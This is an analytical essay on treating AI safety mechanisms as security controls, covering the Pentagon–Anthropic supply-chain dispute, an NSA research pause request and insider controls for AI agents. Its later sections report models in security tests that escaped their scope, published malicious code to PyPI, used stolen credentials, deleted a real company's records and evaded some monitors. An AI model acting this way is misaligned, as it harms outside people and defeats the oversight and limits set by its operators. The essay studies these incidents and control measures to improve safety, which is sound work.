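Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying it, emailed Amodei about the contract wording and said, "I think we are very close here."

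### What Anthropic could see and change

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He wrote that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". The court record shows that Anthropic had much less control over the military's version of Claude than over the public one.

| | Claude for the public | Claude Gov |
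|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene | Records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and cannot intervene |
| Usage policy | Anthropic can close the account of a user who breaks it | A contract term that Anthropic has no technical means to enforce |
| Changes after delivery | Anthropic runs the service and can replace the model | Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down the model |
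| Testing before use | By Anthropic | By the department and outside cloud companies as well |

Anthropic was therefore a key holder for the fraudulent accounts, since it could close them, but not for the Pentagon's Claude. It could not see the military's prompts. It also could not quietly change the model through an update, because a new version of Claude replaces the old one completely and the department decides when to install it.

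### Two laws and two rulings

The government had relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on nearly every claim on 27 August 2026. By then the government had backed away from the argument about secret access. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic because of the company's hostile statements to the press.

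Judge Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it and had not first given the company a chance to respond. She also found that the designation did not fit the law, a 2010 statute on the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. She read it as covering covert acts and hacking, not a supplier that openly insists on contract terms.

She doubted that officials feared sabotage, because they had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply the same product and Michael had kept negotiating after the designation. She also cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model in April. She left the department free to buy AI from any supplier.

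The other law was the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the federal appeals court in Washington can review designations made under it. In April, that court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). On 25 September, it upheld the designation by a 2–1 vote.

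The 2018 law is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to deny or disrupt its use. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), written for a technology trade group that opposes the ruling, says the majority took "manipulate" to mean arranging or controlling something skilfully and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. The majority required no bad motive and looked at "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On that reading, a company that trains its model to refuse a task has manipulated the model's design to deny a function.

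Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had been concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction the department considers unreasonable.

The two laws are worded differently, so each court could be right about the law it applied. The courts disagree more directly about the Constitution. Judge Lin saw retaliation for speech, while the appeals court said the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

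On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) argues, much as Henderson did, that the majority relied on a dictionary where Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November and the September ruling still stood, according to Krumins and Ligon (2026).

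### The case for the Pentagon

The appeals court accepted the argument that a vendor able to influence its model's behavior can, before delivery, stop the model from doing what the military needs. This argument does not depend on a hidden switch or bad intentions. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of principles and to refuse certain tasks. Those refusals remain even when the model runs on a classified network that the company cannot reach.

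The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) adds that such restrictions had stopped Claude "on more than one occasion" from performing tasks that government users requested. There had also been a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in an ongoing military operation overseas. This left the department unsure whether Claude "would perform as needed and intended".

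A commander who plans around a tool needs to know it will work, and a refusal at the wrong moment could lead to deaths, whatever the vendor's motive. Testing reduces that risk but cannot remove it, because nobody can try every request in advance. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

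The vendor's contract can also create uncertainty. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two prohibitions. If the company did not answer or refused, troops could be left unable to act, just as they could if a nuclear unlocking code never arrived. Unlike the president, who controlled the nuclear codes, Anthropic's executives are not accountable to voters.

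Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. Thayer objects to a supplier becoming critical to military missions and then reserving control over lawful uses of its product. On this view, the content of the two prohibitions hardly matters, because a supplier that can impose two today could impose ten later.

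This is a strong argument for choosing another supplier but a weaker one for the designation, partly because the incidents behind the designation were minor. The best-documented refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about Claude's use in the overseas operation, but Anthropic did nothing to stop it, and Amodei told the department he had no objection.

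The argument also applies to almost any AI company, because other developers train their models to refuse things and their models are unpredictable too. The department could have let the agreement lapse or ended it through ordinary procurement, as the legal blog Notice & Comment points out. The government replied in the California case that this would not have removed Claude from products that other contractors supply. Judge Lin thought that existing rules on subcontractors could deal with that, and noted that Michael had not mentioned the problem in his memo. The government did not try to defend Hegseth's order that contractors do no business with Anthropic.

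An "all lawful uses" clause also leaves part of Amodei's objection unanswered. He argued that an authorized user of autonomous weapons, acting lawfully, could kill the wrong people because the model made a mistake, and the clause settles only whether the user is authorized. A contractual restriction is a crude way to prevent that, and the department's own weapons testing might do it better. But dropping the restriction to settle a question of control removes one safeguard against accidents.

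### Limits on others and limits on oneself

Anthropic had technical means of controlling its foreign users, but only a contract to constrain the Pentagon. The government still wanted stronger limits on foreign users and penalized the company over the contract. The armed services had earlier shown a similar pattern, accepting locks on weapons in allied hands long before they accepted them on American missiles.

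The Pentagon had worked under both prohibitions for months, and its own security agency cleared Anthropic while they were in force, so dislike of restraint does not explain the timing of the dispute. The dispute came after the department wanted a wider deployment, Hegseth issued a policy in January 2026 requiring an "any lawful use" clause in AI contracts, and the argument became public. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth accused it of "arrogance and betrayal". A supplier on better terms with the administration might have kept similar limits.

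OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon, announced within hours of the department's break with Anthropic, may be an example. OpenAI and the department allegedly agreed on a "safety layer," which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo. If the department did accept such a layer, it was willing to have safeguards in a model as long as the supplier did not have the last word on their use.

There are also good reasons to treat the two kinds of user differently. A laboratory that opens thousands of accounts under false names breaks terms it pretended to accept. The Pentagon was negotiating its terms openly, and it answers to Congress and the courts. Someone could consistently believe that Anthropic should shut out MiniMax but should not tell the American military how to fight.

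The cases differ too much in law, politics and personality to show how agencies would respond to usage limits in general. The appeals court's ruling matters more for advocates than the contrast between them. If the ruling stands, an agency can treat a supplier's restriction on the agency's own conduct as a security threat, even when the supplier has been completely open about it. A developer would then need a law behind such a restriction, because a developer relying on a contract could lose the agency's business and much of the defence industry's.

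### A request to pause research

In late 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their own cryptography research and to confine any later work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the New York Times report of 3 December, which relied on unnamed sources.

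*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google warned the government that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

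Anthropic and OpenAI responded on 5 December with a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography. They said the weaknesses they had found posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and VandeHei found it unclear whether every laboratory had paused when asked.

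VandeHei compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". According to the article, the NSA has privately "rejected or pulled back" some advanced models. The user interstice (2026), who reposted the article on the forum LessWrong, considers this its most interesting claim. If the claim is right, the agency has had more influence over what laboratories release than any published rule gives it.

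The request shows that an agency may want to restrain American developers as well as foreigners, which the Chip Security Act would not do. But officials were still worried about an adversary with stolen research, and the NSA would have been close to the small team that kept working. The NSA breaks codes as well as making them, so it could benefit from learning about a weakness before anyone else. Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much that benefit influenced the request.

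The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume the discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. Replacing vulnerable encryption would protect people no matter who found the weakness. The NSA has also been urging this replacement, through a public warning and guidance on moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *NSA Weighs Limits on AI Cryptography Research* that OpenAI and Anthropic are speeding up their own move to the new standards. A pause could give other organizations time to follow, but it would delay discoveries only at the laboratories that agree to it.

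## Controls on insiders: lab staff and AI agents

The NSA's request to keep cryptography research within a small team was partly a control on insiders. The fewer people who know a secret, the fewer a foreign spy can recruit or trick. AI developers use similar controls on their staff, and some in the industry want to extend them to AI agents working inside a company's systems. A pitch about insiders comes closer to addressing misalignment than pitches about adversaries and allies, because an AI agent with legitimate access is also an insider.

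### Guarding the weights

Someone who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues for the think tank RAND, lists 38 ways to attack model weights. It describes five levels of security, the lowest meant to stop amateurs and the highest the most capable foreign governments. It recommends keeping the weights on a few closely watched systems, reducing the number of people with access, and running a programme to detect insider threats.

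Controls on insiders mostly combine four measures:

- Access limits give each person or agent only what the job requires. An engineer who works on a chat window can send the model questions without being able to copy its weights.
- Two-person approval requires a second person's consent for a risky step, such as moving the weights or changing the software that protects them. Minuteman crews worked under a similar rule.
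- Logging records who did what, in a place where the people and agents concerned cannot edit the record.
- Authority to stop allows a named person to halt a job or an agent while it is running.

Developers already use versions of these controls. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the chance that the company's models will contribute to a catastrophe, lists security for model weights, isolated test environments, reviews of code changes and filters that block an agent's actions.

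These measures assume that the rest of the organization is sound, as did Wiesner's first objective for nuclear locks, which was to stop one disturbed individual. They do little if a company's leaders order the risky step themselves, because the company holds the keys.

Some measures for protecting model weights work against any kind of thief. Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte, and the systems that store them can send out at most 10 gigabytes a day. Stealing a full copy would take at least 100 days, whether the thief is an engineer, a foreign hacker or the model itself. But an agent can do harm without stealing its weights, so weight security covers only part of the problem.

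### Treating a model like an employee

In his October 2026 essay *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella proposed controls on what models do. He pointed out that engineers could trace the behaviour of older software to particular lines of code but cannot do this with a modern AI model. Companies still give these models sensitive data and let them act on their behalf. He recommended treating the model as a powerful insider, who "can make mistakes or be compromised" even without being malicious.

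In practice, this means putting the controls outside the model, where it cannot change them. The company decides what the model can access, and every meaningful action leaves a tamper-proof record that people can read. No model checks its own work. An authorized person can always pause or shut down a model mid-task, which Nadella compared to pulling an emergency brake. When a system fails, the company tells the people affected and shares what it learned with the industry.

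Nadella set aside "the hard problem of alignment". That is an advantage for preventing accidents, because an emergency brake works whether a model is confused, hijacked or pursuing its own aims. Like the ignition key in the earlier comparison with cars, such controls provide both use control and safety. But they limit the damage from misalignment without correcting it, and somebody has to notice that a model is doing something wrong before pulling the brake.

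Nadella was addressing companies, not security agencies. Microsoft sells AI and security software, so it would probably benefit from the industry standards he called for.

### Four incidents in security tests

The break-ins by Claude models show how such controls might work on a real agent. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July 2026, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. In September, it reported a fourth, from January, and published an assessment of the models' behaviour. By then it had searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

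All four happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organization's computer and retrieve hidden information. An outside company, which Anthropic identified as Irregular, built the exercises. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but the misconfiguration had given it access. The prompts also did not specify which systems were in scope.

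In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 planned to publish malicious code on PyPI, the public site from which most programmers install Python software. It spent most of the session trying to register, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. It eventually published the code, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that scan new software. One of the systems leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter its owner's live database. PyPI removed the code within an hour.

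Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica, but stopped its attack once it realized the mistake. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept saying they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models were also misaligned. It found that they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and were willing to risk harm to finish the task.

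The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the incident separately to other copies of the model, and the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognized such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. Researchers then replayed the moment before it committed to the PyPI plan and added signs that the site was real. In 88% of the replays, up from about 11%, Mythos 5 said the target might be real, but it went ahead about as often as before. It gave up that route only when a message told it outright that the site was on the public internet.

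In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos treated the incidents as failures of containment that long-established security practice could have prevented. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented them. But isolation is not always possible, because many useful agents need the internet. In a separate test, Britain's AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

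### Which controls would have applied

In Anthropic's four incidents, the developer, the chips and the models were all authorized, as the bomber's crew was at Goldsboro. Controls designed to detect unauthorized parties would therefore not have been triggered.

| Mechanism | Would it have applied? |
|---|---|
| Coded lock, as on nuclear weapons | No. The testers would have had the code. |
| Location check on chips | No. Nobody had smuggled the chips. |
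| Export licence or national cap | No. These limit who can obtain chips, and the developer was entitled to them. |
| Mutual guarantee built into chips | Not during the tests. A limit on training might have prevented a model as capable as Mythos 5 from being built. |
| Licensed off-switch in chips | Only if someone had noticed the break-in and refused the next licence. |
| Ban on foreign or unapproved users | No. The developer had approved the tests. |
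| Monitoring of customers | Identity checks would have found nothing. Filters for harmful requests would have stopped the break-ins, but also the tests. |
| Contractual limits on use | Only if someone had turned them into instructions or barriers for the model. |
| Weight security | No. Nobody needed to steal the weights. |
| Two-person approval | Not for starting the tests, which a second person would probably have approved. It could have stopped the model from publishing software. |
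| Logging | Only afterwards. Anthropic found the incidents in its records. |
| Authority to stop an agent | Only if someone had been watching. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. |
| Isolation from the internet | Yes. |

Controls on insiders do better than those on adversaries or allies, but only when they apply to each action the agent takes. A single approval for the whole test would have covered everything that followed.

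Nobody can watch every action for 34 hours, so in practice another AI system has to do much of the checking. Anthropic tested its monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. The filters on its public Fable 5 model would have blocked all three, but they would also have flagged the exercise's opening instructions. Such filters are also normally off during security tests. Another filter checks an agent's actions in Anthropic's coding tool before they happen. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's.

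A monitor that reviews records afterwards would have caught the other two incidents but would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, which worries Anthropic most. Anthropic says it is making that monitor more robust, and that its newer monitors, which block escapes as they happen, reliably catch this behaviour.

### How an agent differs from an employee

Employers vet people by checking their records and talking to people who know them. A new model has no work history, so its developer has to rely on tests. Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of misalignment this severe. They had never included a security exercise that was impossible to solve within its scope and that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

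The company has since built such an exercise. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% and 33% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had described the situation as fake in some way. The exercise really was a simulation, so these rates may not predict what the models would do elsewhere.

Two-person approval also works poorly when copies of the same model fill both roles. As with Sandia's safety subsystems, a second check adds much only if it fails independently of the first, and two copies may miss nearly the same set of dangerous requests. Nadella's advice to use different models should help if those models do not share weaknesses.

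The threat of losing their jobs or going to prison deters many human insiders. A developer can withdraw or retrain a model, but that is more like repairing a machine than punishing a person. AI agents may also stop following a rule sooner than most employees would forget it. Anthropic's researchers inserted a reminder telling Mythos 5 to attack only the systems named in the task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier.

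Loyalty is an even less useful guide. Programmes that look for human insiders watch for grievances, money troubles or divided allegiance. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had tried to hide evidence or had any goal beyond the exercise. The models did harm because they were too determined to complete their assigned task, so screening for disloyalty would not have caught them.

The developer may also have caused the fault. Anthropic looked for a cause in its training and found no definite one, but in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model behaved badly while reasoning that it was in a simulation. These episodes were concentrated in a group of computer tasks, some of which were flawed and had no legitimate solution. In a separate experiment, Anthropic trained a version of Opus 4.8 in settings that encouraged cheating. That version attacked a simulated company in 38% of runs,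 while none of the eight production models did.

When an AI agent misbehaves, its developer has to ask whether training caused the behavior, a question employers rarely face with their staff. Correcting the training may do more good than adding another safeguard. The developer can also rerun the moment before a bad decision many times, changing one detail at a time, which an employer cannot do with a person.

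### An outside review

The remaining risk is difficult to judge when the developer investigates itself. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk report, which covers the company's models as of 15 July 2026. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" previously.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with that rating as their best guess, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training would prevent one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its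 monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic's risk report says that severe misalignment throughout a model, unknown to the company, is "very unlikely". If it did exist, the report considers catastrophic harm only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Controls on insiders would have to work in that situation, and this would become harder as the models improved. Anthropic shared much more private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agreed in November that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But the review said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research.

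The October reviewers saw only the internal version of the risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages. They say that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed no conclusions. A better review would also need better methods. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to undermine human control, and that companies may have trained their models to do well on the tests without making them safer.

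Anthropic has also agreed to let METR investigate the four incidents, with access to transcripts and to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. METR's role is somewhat like that of the second person in two-person approval, except that the agreement doesn't let it veto Anthropic's decisions.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside reviewers depend on staff who will talk to them, and controls on insiders can make talking risky. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, an outside reviewer, to investigate. In early October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had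 also worked on it.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the specific reasons (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

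In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking information to the press or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR. According to the letter, the company was still writing its policies for the investigation while he worked on it.

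Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. According to the letter, Balesni consulted managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting, asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it, and reported the problem within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message.

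Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the former employees have an interest in their own version. A company that builds dangerous technology needs rules about confidential information, and safety staff cannot be exempt from them. But if Wang's account is accurate, the control that failed was an access limit, and punishing the person who reported it would discourage others from reporting similar failures.

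The letter says former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and asks OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. Such rules would let the company protect its secrets without leaving staff to guess what might get them fired. At Sandia, the dispute over the W69 warhead began to progress only after Robert Peurifoy briefed a visiting senator, more than fourteen years after the laboratory's first formal warning. An engineer who feared dismissal for talking to outsiders might not have given that briefing.

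## What the cases share and where they differ

| Case | Who pitched it, and how | What anyone built | Whom it bound | Who held the key | Accidents it would have missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locks on nuclear weapons in NATO | Harold Agnew and Sandia engineers, as a way to keep custody of weapons with allies | Coded and mechanical locks | Allied and American forces in Europe | American custodians or their headquarters | Many fires and crashes, and any accident after unlocking |
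| Locks on American missiles | Accounts differ for Minuteman; a federal committee for submarines, to stop unauthorized launches | A lock that did nothing until 1977; submarine codes by 1997 | American crews | Strategic Air Command at first, then authorities outside the crew | Mechanical faults |
| Nuclear safety devices | Sandia engineers, as protection against accidents and, early on, sabotage | Sensing switches, then strong and weak links | Nobody | Nobody | Accidents to weapons that lacked the devices or had them bypassed |
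| Location checks on chips | Safety advocates and members of Congress, as a way to stop smuggling to China | Prototypes and an Nvidia tool, but no law yet | Foreign buyers | Chip companies, under government rules | Anything a chip does in its approved location |
| Mutual guarantees in chips | Researchers, as a way for rivals to verify limits | Designs and part of a prototype | Every participating country | Several governments together | Harm done by permitted work |
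| Controls on allies' access | US officials, as protection against diversion and foreign misuse | Export licences, caps that never applied, and an 18-day block on two models | Foreigners and, for 18 days, Americans too | The Commerce Department and Anthropic | Harm done by an approved user's AI agent |
| Usage rules for models | Anthropic, to keep out Chinese companies and limit the Pentagon | Bans and monitoring for the public, a contract for the Pentagon | Public users in practice, the Pentagon only on paper | Anthropic for the public version, the Pentagon for its own | Mistakes made during permitted use |
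| Controls on insiders | Developers, RAND and Microsoft's chief executive, as protection against staff and agents who err or turn | Access limits, logs and monitors | Staff and AI agents | The developer | Harm that monitors miss or leaders approve |

Location checks are the clearest case in which people who fear dangerous AI offered a security agency a way to control someone else. Agnew openly wanted American custody. The chip caps came from officials, and most of the pitches about insiders went to companies. The other cases show what happens to controls once somebody has them, so they are useful but only indirect evidence about the strategy.

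Whom a control restrained only partly explains whether agencies supported it. The NATO locks went in quickly even though they also covered American units, and Washington dropped the chip caps even though they fell mostly on foreigners. But no agency in the table quickly accepted a control that bound only its own people. Minuteman got a working lock when the Air Force wanted to save on crews, and submarines got theirs after the Cold War.

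Of the cases in the table, only mutual guarantees use shared keys, and nobody has built such guarantees. Among the AI cases, only the controls on insiders can check each action an agent takes.

### From the pitch to the outcome

An advocate who sells a safety mechanism as a means of control might end up with less safety than expected, in five steps.

1. The stated threat sets the specification. Wiesner's objectives for nuclear locks all concerned people who meant to use a weapon, and the locks he priced dealt only with people. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund compares selling AI chips to China with selling it F-35 fighters, and the bill it supports would verify where chips are. The cases support this step well. Fable 5 is an exception, because officials shut out foreigners but accepted a filter for all users as the remedy.
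2. The specification sets the test of success. On Minuteman, a count of installed locks would have shown success for at least four years before the locks could stop a crew. For AI the step is still a guess, since no chip control has run long enough for anyone to judge it.
3. The buyer becomes the key holder. Strategic Air Command held its own codes until 1977, and the Commerce Department decides on export licences. The pattern is common, but the framing may not be the cause. An armed service would expect to hold the codes to its own missiles however the inventor had described the lock.
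4. Secrecy limits who can check. Security establishments can classify information and restrict who takes part, as *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) points out. By Blair's account, McNamara learned that the Minuteman locks had been useless 27 years after the Air Force fixed them. The cases support this step too, although AI companies also keep secrets without any help from an agency.
5. Risks outside the specification lose their sponsor. This is mostly conjecture. The Air Force did leave the lock on the B61-5 bomb while bypassing a safety device, but cost and ignorance explain much of the delay in nuclear safety.

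Even if each step were 80% likely once the previous one had happened, all five would happen only about a third of the time.

The best evidence against the last step is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published in October 2026 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) It sets out ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents get out of control. The National Security Agency and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency co-wrote it.

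The document defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that break its operator's limits, when neither the operator nor an adversary told it to. This excludes deliberate misuse and covers accidents that location checks and access rules miss. The practices include monitoring the agent, shutting it down, checking its containment before letting it resume, and notifying the government.

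The interest in accidents began before companies disclosed that their agents had broken into real systems. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a meeting in May with more than 400 participants, and the resulting report covers malfunctions and unintended actions as well as attacks. Security agencies can therefore work on accident prevention and controls at the same time. So far they have only given advice, whereas the Chip Security Act would be binding.

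### What advocates gain

Comparing the two nuclear pitches gives the best argument for presenting safety mechanisms as ways to control other actors. Kennedy ordered locks for NATO about eighteen months after Agnew toured the bases. Sandia warned about unsafe bombs on alert aircraft, but the W69 missile didn't come off those aircraft permanently until sixteen years later. This gap exaggerates the effect of the framing, because a lock was easier to add than a new safety system. But engineering doesn't explain the whole delay, since taking a missile off an aircraft requires none, and nobody powerful wanted to do it.

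The contrast is similar for chips. Location checks have a bill in Congress and a product from Nvidia, while mutual guarantees depend mainly on philanthropists and a British research funder. Mutual guarantees are also much harder to build, so framing again explains only part of the difference in support. An advocate could still reasonably conclude that a modest mechanism with a sponsor is worth more than a better one without a sponsor.

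Controls can also make accidents somewhat less likely. A lock added another open switch to a bomb's arming circuit, and limits on chip smuggling and distillation could reduce the number of developers with dangerous models.

Some institutions could later help verify an agreement about AI chips. Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to look for cheating on such an agreement and report it to an international body, much as they do for nuclear weapons. Officials who had spent years tracing smuggled chips would be better at this than officials without that experience.

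The strategy may also win allies in government, though their support may not last. Donald Cotter helped promote the nuclear lock and championed early safety switches, but later reacted angrily to Sandia's warning. Senator Glenn, who helped break the deadlock over the W69, had been briefed on accidents rather than control.

### What advocates risk

A rival that sees a safety mechanism as a weapon against it has a reason to design around the mechanism. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, Boudreaux et al. (2025), concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China's suspicion of tracked chips fits that pattern, although its push to replace American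 chips began earlier.

The sponsor may also exempt itself, and there is better evidence for this objection. The Air Force neutralized its own missile locks, and the Chip Security Act covers only exported chips. By the Action Fund's own figures, the United States controls most of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. Unless much of that capacity is in exported chips, the Act would not cover most of the computing power that could train a dangerous model.

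Wider deployment is a subtler risk, because people can become more willing to deploy a technology once it has controls. General Stevenson liked locks because they would let him disperse his weapons, and the Action Fund argues that location checks would let American companies export more chips. Hatz cites a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues (2022), in which spending on safety can increase risk by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. Nobody has published an estimate of whether tracked chips would have this effect.

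There is little evidence for critics' further fear that an agency will buy a control and consider accidents dealt with. None of the cases shows an agency cutting its work on accidents because it had bought a lock. General Partridge's group did tell Kennedy in 1961, only months after the Goldsboro crash, that safeguards against accidental detonation were adequate. But the new locks were not yet in service, so they cannot have caused this complacency.

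### Whose survival is at stake

Political scientists use "securitization" to mean persuading an audience that something threatens survival and so justifies extraordinary measures. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) explains that, according to the theory, nothing is a security issue by nature.

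The theory distinguishes the person making the claim, the audience that has to accept it, and the "referent object", the thing whose survival is said to be at stake. In the pitch for chip tracking, the audience is Congress and the referent object is the United States. When researchers signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, the referent object was humanity. Scholars call attempts to get states to protect all of humanity "macrosecuritization".

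*High vs. Low AGI* uses the theory to predict where such claims will succeed. People who use AI every day can compare a warning about it with their own experience. Nobody has experience of a future system that outperforms humans at almost everything, so warnings about it meet less resistance.

Whether a threat is presented as one to the nation or to humanity may affect what governments do. The political scientist Nathan Sears (2023) compared ten threats, including nuclear weapons, the ozone hole and climate change, and found that great powers tended to fail to protect humanity when arguments about national survival won. International control of atomic energy failed that way, while the effort to protect the ozone layer succeeded. This comparison should make advocates cautious, but it does not isolate the effect of language. Atomic bombs gave their owners military power, which ozone-damaging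 chemicals did not, so governments had a stronger reason to keep the bombs however the problem was described.

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* similarly distinguishes the language of threats, which names an adversary and justifies extraordinary measures, from the language of risks, which leads to prevention through ordinary regulation. The paper concludes that managing risks is more sustainable and makes cooperation easier. Advocates who choose the control framing are using the language of threats, usually because officials in Washington respond to it.

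Leicht, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, gives a political reason for that choice. Republicans have little appetite for regulating a commercial product, but may want a strategic capability to be safe and reliable. The essay, a reply to the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, expects five costs:

- Outside experts and voters lose influence, because the government can say that they have not seen the secret information.
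- The change is hard to reverse once companies have defence contracts and the Pentagon has a budget for AI.
- Unequal access to advanced AI makes conflict between states more likely.
- Government involvement weakens the competition and investment behind American AI.
- Military competition leads developers to cut corners on safety.

The cases most strongly support the claim that outside scrutiny is lost. They give less support to the claim of irreversibility, at least for export rules, because the government withdrew the chip caps before they applied and the Fable 5 order after 18 days. Leicht also argued in early 2025 that the United States was not securitizing AI very much. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the NSA's reported request to pause research have since made that argument harder to defend.

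*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* argues that advocates who present an arms race as a way to keep AI safe can end up weakening the safety thresholds for military AI.

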